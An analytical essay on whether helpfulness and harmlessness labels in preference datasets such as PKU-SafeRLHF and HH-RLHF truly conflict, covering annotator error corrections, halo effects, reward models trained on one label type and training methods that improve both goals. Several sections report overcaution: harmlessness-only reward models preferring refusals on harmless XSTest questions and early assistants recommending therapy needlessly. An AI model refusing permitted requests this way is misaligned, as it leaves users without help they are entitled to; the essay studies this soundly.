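Suppose that each question about a pair has a correct answer, meaning the one annotators would give if they made no random errors. Each annotator independently gives the wrong answer with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is:

a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

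The equation has a second solution above 50%, which would mean annotators are usually wrong. Dai and colleagues report 69.00% agreement on helpfulness, which corresponds to an error rate of about 19%, and 66.53% agreement on safety, which corresponds to about 21%.

A pair lands in the wrong category, conflicting or not, when exactly one of its two labels is wrong. If both are wrong, the errors cancel: two labels that should both favour response A both favour B, and the pair still doesn't conflict. With eₕ and eₛ as the error rates for helpfulness and safety, the chance of exactly one error is:

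ε = eₕ(1 − eₛ) + eₛ(1 − eₕ) = 0.19 × 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.81 = 0.32

If c is the real conflict rate, the rate in the recorded labels, d, is:

d = c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)ε = c(1 − 2ε) + ε

With no real conflicts, c is 0 and the recorded rate is ε, or 32%. To get from the recorded 53.83% to the real rate, the formula has to run backwards:

c = (d − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.5383 − 0.3228) / 0.3544 = 0.61

For 10,000 pairs, the model gives the following breakdown:

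| | Labels conflict | Labels agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 4,118 | 1,963 | 6,081 |
| No real conflict | 1,265 | 2,654 | 3,919 |
| Total | 5,383 | 4,617 | 10,000 |

About 23% of the recorded conflicts would be false, but 43% of the pairs whose labels agree would hide a real conflict.

In this model, a conflict is "real" if it would remain without random annotator errors. A real conflict isn't necessarily a trade-off. For example, if the instructions lead every annotator to call compliant answers more helpful, the resulting conflicts still count as real.

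### Why errors pull the rate towards 50%

The formula is easier to interpret when both rates are measured from 50%:

d − 50% = (1 − 2ε) × (c − 50%)

When ε is 32%, the recorded conflict rate is on the same side of 50% as the real rate, but only about a third as far from it. A real rate of 0% would be recorded as 32%, 20% as 39%, 50% as 50%, 80% as 61%, and 100% as 68%. So if most pairs really agree, independent errors cannot cause most pairs to be recorded as conflicting.

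The correction also multiplies other uncertainties by 2.8, so a sampling margin of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes almost three points in the estimate. If someone had read the harmlessness field backwards, the estimated real rate would be 39% instead of 61%.

A conflict rate near 50% could come from random labels or from perfectly accurate labels for two unrelated qualities. Random labels alone are unlikely to explain a rate of 53.83%, which is more than seven standard errors above 50% in a sample of 10,000 independent pairs. But if only 8% of pairs were clear conflicts and annotators labelled the rest at random, the conflict rate would be about 54%.

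The agreement rates rule out that last possibility, at least if they apply to the 10K set, because annotators who labelled 92% of pairs at random would agree with each other only 54% of the time. A conflict rate is therefore much more informative when reported with an agreement rate for the same data.

### What if the errors are not independent?

An annotator who gives both labels and mixes up the two responses will probably get both labels wrong, so the pair is still correctly counted as an agreement or a conflict. Such correlated errors create fewer false conflicts than independent errors.

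Annotators' habits can have a larger effect. Some may choose the response they like for both labels, which removes conflicts. Others may expect the safer response to be less helpful, as Ji and colleagues' guidelines for the full release suggest, and give opposite labels when unsure.

The table below shows how the estimate changes. In the rows about habits, the habit determines both labels in the stated share of pairs, and annotators make independent errors at the original rates in the remaining pairs.

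| Assumption | Recorded rate if no pair really conflicts | Real rate implied by 53.83% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 32% | 61% |
| Errors in the two labels have a correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 56% |
| 90% of labels are correct | 18% | 56% |
| Each label is a majority vote of three annotators | 19% | 56% |
| Annotators choose the same response for both labels in 10% of pairs | 29% | 78% |
| Annotators choose the same response for both labels in 20% of pairs | 26% | 99% |
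| Annotators give opposite labels in 10% of pairs | 39% | 46% |
| Annotators give opposite labels in 20% of pairs | 46% | 28% |

Lower error rates change the estimate only from 61% to 56%, but annotators' habits can change it to almost any value. Unlike independent errors, habits can also push the recorded conflict rate across 50%. Even with no real conflicts, the labels would conflict in 53.83% of pairs if annotators gave opposite labels out of habit in 32% of pairs and made independent errors in the rest.

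The table includes rows for 90% accuracy and majority voting because the released labels may be more accurate than the agreement rates suggest. If approval meant that a label was correct, the researchers' approval rate of at least 90% would correspond to an error rate of 10% or less. It is unclear whether the released labels combine several judgements.

The agreement rates and the conflict rate also come from different samples. Dai and colleagues measured agreement during the annotation for *Safe RLHF*, while Li and colleagues counted conflicts in the 10K set. If annotators agreed on only 60% of the 10K labels, the implied real conflict rate would be 69%.

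### Errors in close pairs

In the model, every pair has the same chance of error, but annotators probably make most of their errors when two responses are nearly equal. In the extreme case, they are always right about clear pairs and choose at random for close ones. Agreement of 69.00% would then mean 38% of pairs are clear on helpfulness, since annotators agree on all of these and on half of the rest. By the same reasoning, 33% would be clear on safety.

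The implied number of conflicts depends on whether the same pairs are clear on both qualities:

- If they overlap as much as possible, 33% of pairs are clear on both, and 62% of those must conflict to produce the recorded 53.83%. Clear conflicts then make up 20% of the dataset.
- If being clear on one quality has nothing to do with being clear on the other, only 13% of pairs are clear on both. About 80% of those must conflict, so clear conflicts make up 10% of the dataset.

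In either case, most of the recorded conflicts involve at least one label chosen at random. We can't tell from the labels whether the close pairs contain real conflicts that annotators failed to notice.

The accuracy of Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models is evidence against this extreme. A model cannot predict random errors, so errors in the test labels limit its accuracy. If errors are equally likely in every pair, a perfect model would match only 81% of the helpfulness labels and 79% of the safety labels. If all the errors come from random guesses on close pairs, the limits fall to 69% and 67%.

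In the first round of training, the reward model predicted 78.13% of the helpfulness labels in its test data, and the cost model predicted 74.47% of the harmlessness labels. Versions trained on data from all three rounds reached 73.95% and 70.44%. All four figures are above the coin-toss limits and below the limits for evenly spread errors, so the errors were probably not confined to close pairs. But this comparison assumes the agreement rates apply to the test labels, and any responses shared between the test and training pairs would inflate accuracy.

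Collecting about ten labels per pair would be a more direct test. If errors are evenly spread, the labels on most pairs should split roughly eight to two. If errors are concentrated in close pairs, annotators should be unanimous on some pairs and split about evenly on the others.

The larger problem for the model is non-random disagreement, such as the differences in personal preference that Zhang and colleagues describe. The 19% and 21% are therefore better read as upper estimates of random error than as measurements of it, provided that annotators don't share the same mistakes.

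### Correcting a correlation for rating errors

Rating errors weaken correlations for the same reason that they pull conflict rates towards 50%. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this effect, known as the correction for attenuation, in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that does not come from random error. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* treats each observed score as a true value plus an error, and assumes that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. When two sets of scores contain such errors, each set becomes more spread out, but the errors don't make the two sets rise and fall together. The observed correlation is therefore closer to zero than the true one, and collecting more observations does not correct this.

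The correction for conflict rates is a special case of Spearman's. If each label is 1 or −1 depending on which response wins, and each response is equally likely to win, the correlation between the two labels is 1 − 2d, or −0.077. The reliability of each label is 2a − 1, which is 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. Dividing −0.077 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives −0.22, which corresponds to the same real conflict rate of 61%.

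For HelpSteer2, the weighted kappas that Wang and colleagues report can serve as approximate reliabilities. They describe individual ratings, but each published score averages three. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of one rating, ρ, into that of an average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging three helpfulness ratings, each with a reliability of 0.791, gives a score with a reliability of 0.92. In the next table, the "highest r possible" is the correlation with helpfulness that would appear if an attribute's true values matched helpfulness perfectly and all errors were independent.

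| Attribute | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average | Highest r possible | Observed r | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.943 | 1.03 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.498 | 0.62 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.181 | 0.23 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.060 | 0.07 |

Verbosity remains almost unrelated to helpfulness after the correction, so random rating errors are not hiding a strong straight-line relationship. The correction is mainly useful for telling whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two qualities are really unrelated, as Schumacker explains in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*.

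### Does a halo effect link correctness and helpfulness?

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the corrected value of 1.03 for correctness means that one of the assumptions is wrong. The observed correlation of 0.943 is slightly higher than independent errors allow. Schumacker mentions reporting such values as 1.0, but that would hide the evidence of a wrong assumption.

The excess is small, and it would disappear if one rating had a reliability of 0.85 instead of 0.79. But the reliabilities are more likely to be too high than too low, because the researchers filtered out ratings that disagreed. Using the kappas from before the final filtering (0.706 and 0.715) raises the corrected correlation to 1.07.

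The original HelpSteer provides stronger evidence. Only one annotator rated each response, so averaging could not reduce the errors. Even if the ratings were as reliable as those in the final HelpSteer2 data, independent errors would limit the correlation to 0.79, but the observed correlation is 0.8525. The limit falls to 0.47 with the kappas from the initial HelpSteer2 collection, which may be a fairer comparison.

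Using one dataset's reliability for another is risky. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this by simulating a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varying only how much the answers differed in quality. A common measure of reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, because errors account for more of the variation in scores when answers differ little. Helpfulness scores vary less in HelpSteer than in HelpSteer2, so their reliability is probably lower, which would make the excess correlation larger.

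One possible cause is a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences every individual score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for this in human ratings to work the psychologist Edward Thorndike published in 1920. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports an example in which one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence and physique correlated at 0.51. The two qualities should have little to do with each other, so the judge's general opinion of each cadet probably affected both scores.

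Correctness and helpfulness are much more closely related than intelligence and physique. A wrong answer is usually unhelpful, and a high correlation between them would be expected without any halo effect. Only the part above the limit for independent errors requires another explanation. Besides a halo effect, there are at least two possibilities:

- An annotator who misses a factual mistake will overrate the response's correctness, and may then overrate its helpfulness for that reason.
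- A strict annotator may give low scores for both attributes, and a lenient one high scores for both.

Errors that an annotator makes on both ratings also cannot explain most of the correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2. With a reliability of 0.92, random error accounts for only 8% of the variation in the average scores. Even if each annotator's errors on the two ratings always matched, the true correlation would still have to be about 0.94. However, this calculation treats any bias common to all annotators as part of the true score. If a confident tone makes every annotator overrate both qualities, the calculation does not count that as error.

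Researchers could compare one person's correctness rating with another person's helpfulness rating of the same response to remove errors that come from individual annotators. If the correlation fell by more than expected from the ratings' reliabilities, the original correlation would be partly due to one person giving both scores.

### Evidence from AI judges

High correlations between scores are weak evidence of a halo effect for AI judges too. In a factor analysis of 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one underlying factor, with loadings of 0.81 to 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. The judge's overall rating of an answer may have influenced its other scores, but better answers may also really be more correct, complete and well written.

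Safety loaded at only 0.10 on the same factor, which suggests that the judge's general impression of an answer had little effect on its safety score. But the answers came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of mostly coding problems, where safety probably varied too little for a correlation to appear.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate halo effects from real relationships between qualities. The study compared AI models with trained human raters who had scored several traits of the same essays. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to estimate the effects of each essay's quality and each rater's strictness, then measured how strongly the remaining differences in scores for one trait correlated with those for another.

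| Essay set | Two human raters | AI judges (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Set 8 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 |

By this measure, humans showed a larger halo effect than most of the AI judges. But when Sunkavalli fitted the model to the human scores alone, the human raters' values fell to between 0 and 0.26. The method is therefore too sensitive to its settings to show whether people or AI judges have the larger halo effect.

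An experiment on Portuguese essays is easier to interpret because it kept the essays and judges the same. Asking six AI judges to score each quality in a separate request, instead of all at once, lowered the median remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli ran this test after the planned study and calls it exploratory, but it suggests that scoring several qualities together can create part of the correlation between them.

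A halo effect would lower the conflict rate by leading annotators to prefer the same response for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Having different people give the two labels would show how large this effect is. If the conflict rate rose, annotators who gave both labels had probably been letting one judgement influence the other. If it fell, they may have been giving opposite labels because they expected the two goals to conflict.

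## What do reward models trained on one kind of label say about the other?

A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels usually scores the wrong response higher on tests of everyday helpfulness. One trained only on helpfulness labels usually scores the wrong response higher when the right one is a refusal. Both do far worse than chance, which random labelling errors cannot explain. However, the evidence comes from HH-RLHF, where the two kinds of label belong to different conversations, so it does not show how often the labels would conflict on the same pair of responses.

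### Why accuracy below 50% is informative

The test is to train a reward model on one kind of label and measure how often its scores match the other kind. The scores would match about half the time if the training labels were random or the two qualities were unrelated. They match less often than that if responses that are better on one quality tend to be worse on the other.

Random errors in the test labels pull a model's measured accuracy towards 50%, just as they do with conflict rates. With 20% of the test labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 10% would score 26%. A score far below 50% therefore, if anything, understates how strongly the two kinds of label oppose each other. Random errors in the training labels weaken what the model learns, but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong.

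A reward model trained on pure noise still develops arbitrary biases, such as scoring short responses highly. If every correct response in a test is long, that bias alone could produce a test score near zero. Another training run would probably produce a different bias, so a low test score is convincing only if it recurs across runs.

### The original mixing experiment

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data could not affect the result. They repeated this with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

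Models trained on only one kind of label scored "significantly worse than chance" on the other, though the exact accuracies appear only in a graph. The result is more striking because the labels were noisy. Researchers at Anthropic agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of some 320 test comparisons. If both groups made random errors equally often, each was wrong about a quarter of the time, so even a model that put every pair in the wrong order would score about 25% rather than 0%.

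Training on both kinds of label mostly solved the problem, especially for large models. When Bai and colleagues made harmlessness errors count ten times as much during training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that the models first classify the kind of conversation and then score it by the matching standard, and that larger models are better at telling the two kinds apart.

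Mixing datasets does not always worsen performance. Large models trained on both HH-RLHF and comparisons of summaries did as well on both tasks as models trained on either dataset alone. The drop in performance from combining helpfulness and harmlessness labels therefore has something to do with those two sets of labels in particular.

### A larger study with 54 reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the comparison with outside tests. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2 on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels and both together, running each combination three times for a total of 54 reward models. The models are all small by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

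The tests below come from *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of response pairs with a known correct choice. Random guessing would score 50% in every row, and each figure is an average over 18 models.

| Test | What the correct response does | Harmlessness-only | Helpfulness-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | Answers an everyday request well | 17.83% | 87.39% | 88.44% |
| AlpacaEval Length | The same, with average lengths matched | 37.54% | 79.06% | 76.67% |
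| XSTest, should respond | Answers a harmless question that sounds dangerous | 5.76% | 91.36% | 63.91% |
| XSTest, should refuse | Refuses a harmful request | 98.67% | 11.51% | 86.08% |
| Refusals Dangerous | Refuses a dangerous request | 95.78% | 0.22% | 41.56% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | Follows the instruction given, not a similar one | 74.25% | 23.47% | 21.35% |

The low scores recur across all six model architectures, as the test requires. For each one, the harmlessness-only average was between 7% and 35% on AlpacaEval Easy and between 3% and 8% on the XSTest questions that deserve an answer.

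The XSTest results also show that neither kind of specialised model had learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Harmlessness-only models chose the refusal for 98.67% of the harmful requests and 94.24% of the harmless ones, while helpfulness-only models chose it for 11.51% and 8.64%. Only the models trained on both kinds of label clearly distinguished the two, choosing the refusal for 86% of the harmful requests and 36% of the harmless ones.

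Response length seems to explain part of the opposition. When the two responses have similar average lengths, harmlessness-only models' accuracy rises from 17.83% to 37.54%, while helpfulness-only models' accuracy falls. The models may have learned to associate harmlessness with brevity, but the two AlpacaEval tests also use responses from different language models, which could contribute to the change.

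### Exceptions on adversarial tests

Harmlessness-only models did better than helpfulness-only models on several tests of helpfulness. The largest gaps were on the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the wrong response looks helpful but does not do what the user asked. On one of these parts, Neighbor, the harmlessness-only models scored 74.25% and the helpfulness-only models 23.47%. The harmlessness-only models also did better, by smaller margins, on tests of factual accuracy and of following precise instructions.

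Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust against deceptive responses. A simpler explanation is that these models give lower scores to responses that look helpful. That would lower their accuracy on AlpacaEval, where the response that looks better usually is better, and raise it on the LLMBar comparisons designed so that the more attractive response is wrong. On LLMBar's ordinary comparisons, which were not designed this way, the accuracy of the harmlessness-only models fell to 44%, below the 61% of the helpfulness-only models.

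The exceptions still matter for the question of a trade-off because they show that a model trained for harmlessness penalizes certain features that often accompany helpfulness, rather than helpfulness itself. Those features can be misleading.

### What mixed training loses

To measure what the mixed models had lost, Tanwar and Atanasova defined a retention score, which is the share of items that the mixed model got right among those that at least one of the two specialised models got right. Average retention was 62% on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. Retention on individual tests was as high as 96%, on the hard version of AlpacaEval, and as low as 24%, on LLMBar Neighbor.

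Low retention does not necessarily mean that the mixed model lost an ability. If one model always preferred refusals and another always preferred answers, one of them would be right on every XSTest item, although neither could tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The retention score would then equal the mixed model's accuracy. The real specialised models come close to this behaviour, so the measure overstates their judgement.

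Average accuracy gives a more favourable picture of mixed training:

| Reward models | 17 helpfulness tests | 8 harmlessness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness-only | 51% | 31% |
| Harmlessness-only | 44% | 71% |
| Both | 50% | 61% |

These averages, calculated from the published results, include some tests with more than two responses, where random guessing would score below 50%. Mixed training lowered the helpfulness average by about one point and the harmlessness average by about ten. One likely reason for the difference is that only about 27% of HH-RLHF's pairs have harmlessness labels. Unlike Bai and colleagues in 2022, the researchers did not hold the amount of data constant.

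The loss of accuracy from mixed training may also depend on model size. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the smallest SmolLM2 model was about six points less accurate after mixed training than the average of its specialised versions, and the largest was about one point less accurate. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend.

The mixed models' scores also lay closer to zero, even when they ranked a pair correctly. A result from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, helps to explain this. They studied reward models trained on labels that depend on something missing from the data, such as which question the annotator was answering. With enough data, such a model ranks responses by their Borda count:

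Borda count of a response = average probability that it beats another response

Suppose a borderline request has three possible responses: a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal. Helpfulness labels rank them in that order, and harmlessness labels rank them in reverse. If a reward model is trained on equal numbers of each label, every comparison splits evenly and all three responses get the same score. If 60% are helpfulness labels, the model ranks all three in the helpfulness order, but with small gaps between the scores.

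This applies when the model cannot predict the kind of label from the prompt. In HH-RLHF it often can, which would explain why models trained on both kinds do well on clear cases and poorly on some others.

### Neurons behind the two preferences

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons responsible. For each specialised model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data and ablated them by setting their activations to zero.

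| Specialised model | XSTest items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness-only | Should refuse | 98.67% | 71.18% |
| Harmlessness-only | Should respond | 5.76% | 32.83% |
| Helpfulness-only | Should refuse | 11.51% | 27.49% |
| Helpfulness-only | Should respond | 91.36% | 70.12% |

The harmlessness-only models lost an average of 12 points across all the harmlessness tests, while their helpfulness scores improved slightly. The helpfulness-only models lost 7 points on helpfulness and gained about 5 on harmlessness. The researchers conclude that the neurons support one goal and suppress the other.

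The gains are weaker evidence of suppression than they appear. Every figure in the table moved towards 50%, as would happen if the ablation had simply damaged the model. Such damage would raise any score that started below chance. GPT-2 medium is an exception because its preference reversed. After ablation, its harmlessness-only version chose correctly on 71% of the items that should be answered and only 39% of those that should be refused. GPT-2 large barely changed.

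The helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Randomly selecting the same number of neurons per layer gave 30%, so much of the overlap comes from how the neurons are distributed across layers. In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while ablating the neurons specific to one goal lowered it by at most 1.2 points. By the study's definition of overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either goal-specific group, but ablating it had at least five times the effect.

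To test whether the shared neurons represent features useful for both goals, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored the result +1 if the two transplants changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, and −0.04 on helpfulness tests, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. The specialised models therefore use the shared neurons in opposing ways mainly on tests about refusing, with little sign of conflict elsewhere.

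### Rankings of reward models

If the two goals conflicted in general, reward models that judge helpfulness well might judge harmlessness badly. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 reward models on more than 18,000 pairs of responses, most of them to requests from real users. Among the ten best models, the correlation between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings was −0.57. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off.

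The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, ten models would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 9% of the time. Selecting the ten best models overall also favours a negative correlation, because a model that is weak on harmlessness can make the list only if it is strong on helpfulness.

Among all 19 models, the correlation is positive, so models that are better at one task tend to be better at the other. The correlation is +0.55 on the harder version of the test, in which the model must rank the best response above several worse ones.

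All 19 models scored above 50% on both kinds of pair, so none showed the below-chance pattern. GPT-4o chose correctly on 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs and 81.4% of the harmlessness pairs. GPT-4 supplied the correct answers, which may have favoured GPT-4o because the two models are related. Still, a single judge can apply both standards when told which one to use. Zhou and colleagues told models such as GPT-4o which quality to assess, whereas a model trained on one part of HH-RLHF has been trained on only one standard.

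### Opposite labels or different prompts?

The main objection to the HH-RLHF results is that they may reflect the choice of prompts. Refusing was usually the best response when crowdworkers collecting harmlessness labels tried to provoke bad behaviour, but usually a failure when those collecting helpfulness labels asked for ordinary assistance. A reward model trained on only one set of labels could learn to favour refusing or complying in general, even on prompts where that is the wrong response.

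Under these conditions, accuracy could fall far below 50% even if the two labels agreed on every pair. Suppose the refusal is both safer and more helpful for every dangerous request, and the full answer is better on both counts for every ordinary request. A reward model trained only on the dangerous requests could learn to prefer refusals everywhere, and it would get nearly every ordinary request wrong.

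Several findings suggest that the specialised models learned something like a style of reply. Their choices on XSTest were nearly uniform, as a learned style would produce. Bai and colleagues could also tell the two kinds of prompt apart from a language model's activations, using a detector that had seen no harmlessness data. They also observed that refusing is easy to learn, because a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a good harmlessness score. Some of their early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure.

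The labelling task may have strengthened the effect. Crowdworkers chose the *more harmful* response, and the conversation continued from there. A bare refusal is seldom the more harmful option, so the label almost always favours it. After the first turn, the assistant had often already behaved badly, which left few examples of good replies to difficult requests. BeaverTails (Ji et al.) adds that some turns in HH-RLHF's conversations have little to do with helpfulness or harmlessness.

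The objection does not show that the labels are mostly noise, because training on random labels could not have led 18 separately trained models to score refusals higher. The labels must contain a consistent pattern, which for dangerous requests may well reflect a real tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. But the test cannot show whether the pattern comes from that tension, from the way crowdworkers made their choices or from the selection of prompts.

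### A fairer test on pairs with both labels

A test on PKU-SafeRLHF could address the objection about prompts, because Ji and colleagues confirm that its helpfulness and harmlessness labels cover the same pairs. The test could use the group's published reward and cost models, which *Negating Negatives* (2024) used to evaluate its results. These models are about 74% and 70% accurate on the labels they were trained on, but published accuracies on the opposite label are hard to find.

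The conflict rate gives a rough prediction. If a is a model's accuracy on its own label and d is the conflict rate, and if the model is equally accurate on conflicting and other pairs:

accuracy on the other label = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

Given the 53.83% that Li and colleagues found, the reward model should match about 48% of the harmlessness labels and the cost model about 48% of the helpfulness labels, both close to chance. Scores as far from chance as those in the HH-RLHF studies should therefore not reappear unless the models have learned more than the average relationship between the labels.

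The reward model's actual match with the harmlessness labels could be anywhere from 20%, if all of its errors fell on pairs whose labels agree, to 72%, if they all fell on conflicting pairs. A result near 20% would suggest that the model had learned to favor compliance in general, even where the annotators considered the refusal more helpful.

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) has already used the two models to relabel 10,000 pairs that had both human labels. Comparing the new labels with the original ones would give the missing accuracies. But the models were trained on the full dataset, so a fair test needs pairs outside it.

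The closest existing result is the cost model's performance on *RewardBench*. It chose correctly on 61.7% of the chat pairs overall and on 43.0% of AlpacaEval Easy, where HH-RLHF's harmlessness-only models averaged 17.83%. AlpacaEval Easy has only 100 pairs, so 43.0% is within sampling error of chance. Harmlessness labels therefore need not teach a model to reject good answers to everyday requests. The two results are not fully comparable, because the cost model has 7 billion parameters and the lowest HH-RLHF scores came from GPT-2. The cost model's results also depend on reversing the sign of its scores. Without that step, 61.7% would become 38.3%.

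Even on pairs with both labels, a reward model trained on helpfulness labels could predict the harmlessness labels poorly because of the labeling instructions. If the instructions equate helpfulness with compliance, the model would learn to do the same. Researchers could test this by collecting new helpfulness labels for the same pairs, under a definition that lets refusals count as helpful, and training a second reward model on them. If the second model predicted the harmlessness labels much more accurately, the original definition would account for much of the opposition between the two kinds of label.

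## Can a different response be both more helpful and safer?

When one response in a pair is more helpful and the other is safer, a third can often be more helpful and safer than either, provided the request has a useful answer that does no harm. Several training methods have made models both more helpful and safer, most clearly when the starting model was poor or refused bluntly. When the only full answer is dangerous, a safe response can be more useful than a refusal, but it can't give the user everything they asked for. How many conflicting pairs involve each kind of request is unknown.

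### Four responses to one request

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in an attic. The table gives four invented responses with scores from 0 to 10.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: Burn the nest out with petrol | 6 | 2 |
| B: "I can't help with that" | 1 | 6 |
| C: Call a pest controller | 4 | 8 |
| D: How to recognise the nest, treat it safely and decide when to call a professional | 9 | 9 |

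```
Safety
 9 |                          D
 8 |           C
 7 |
 6 |  B
 5 |
 4 |
 3 |
 2 |                 A
 1 |
 0 +------------------------------
   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9    Helpfulness
```

A response that lies above and to the right of another beats it on both goals. A and B conflict because A is more helpful and B is safer. C beats B on both goals but still conflicts with A. If only these three were available, A and C would form the Pareto front, and a developer would have to choose between them. D beats all three on both goals, so if it were also available, the developer would not have to trade one goal for the other.

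One response like D is enough to rule out a trade-off between A and B. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the trade-off is real, because another model or a person might still write one.

### Constructing a better response for each conflicting pair

Li and colleagues tried to produce a response like D for each conflicting pair. They trained one DPO model per goal and combined the models' predictions in different proportions to write new responses. The models then listed weaknesses in each draft and rewrote it. A draft or rewrite qualified only if it scored above both original responses on every measure. If several qualified, the researchers kept the one with the highest average score.

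| Data | Conflicting pairs used | New responses that passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | 2,500 | 2,102 | 84% |
| HelpSteer (correctness and verbosity) | 582 | 369 | 63% |

These success rates are probably too high, because the trained models scored their own work. The filter used six models, but they were all versions or blends of the same two, so they probably shared many errors. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also favours responses that the models overrate.

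The scoring formula may add another bias. Li and colleagues print it without the reference model that DPO's implicit scores normally use. This may be a misprint, but if they used the formula as printed, the filter favoured any text to which the models assigned high probability, which usually includes text the models generated themselves.

As an external check, Li and colleagues scored the new responses with separately released reward models. For the safety data, they used the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. On average, the new responses were much safer than the safer originals, but about 0.4 points (12%) less helpful than the more helpful originals. By this measure, the typical new response resembles C more than D. Some responses may still have beaten both originals, but the researchers do not report how many.

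On HelpSteer, the new responses scored 6% higher on correctness and 27% higher on verbosity than the better originals. This is weak evidence about trade-offs, since a longer answer is not necessarily better. The paper reports no human evaluation of the new responses for either dataset.

In one published example, a user asks what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children. The original response recommends better childcare, access to contraceptives and tax credits for people who delay having children. The rewrite adds an opening sentence about people's right to make their own reproductive choices and keeps nearly everything else. An annotator might consider it safer and just as helpful, although the new sentence fits awkwardly with the tax credits that follow.

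### Training that improved both goals

*Safe RLHF* provides human evidence of a joint improvement. Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, and trained it in three rounds. Evaluators then compared the models' responses to the same prompts, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

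| Judge | Helpfulness lead over Alpaca-7B | Expected win rate | Harmlessness lead over Alpaca-7B | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +363.86 | 89% | +237.98 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | 80% | +268.31 | 82% |

The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Alpaca was weak enough at the start to have plenty of room to improve in both helpfulness and safety. The gains therefore show that its responses were far from the Pareto front, but not whether a well-trained model must eventually choose between the two goals.

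The training method also affected the result. Dai and colleagues rewarded helpfulness while requiring the average harm score to stay below a limit. The penalty for harm grew when the score was above the limit and shrank when it was below. They compared this with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one goal but worsened the other, and even moderate ones produced smaller gains than the adjustable penalty. Some of the apparent trade-off can therefore come from how developers combine the two goals in training.

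Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, tested a stronger starting point at OpenAI. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to comply and when to refuse, while the other learned to be as helpful as possible within the safety policy. The second model's reward was helpfulness multiplied by safety, so a seriously unsafe answer received no reward, however helpful it was. Helpfulness included "indirect" help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives.

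Human reviewers compared the models on 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement of safety instead of OpenAI's policy. They also compared GPT-5, which had the new training, with the older o3, which had learned to refuse.

| Models compared | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| New training and refusal training, otherwise matched | 90% and 87% | 53% and 30% |
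| GPT-5 and o3 | 90% and 85% | 56% and 32% |

In the remaining comparisons, neither response was judged more helpful. The matched pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in many other ways.

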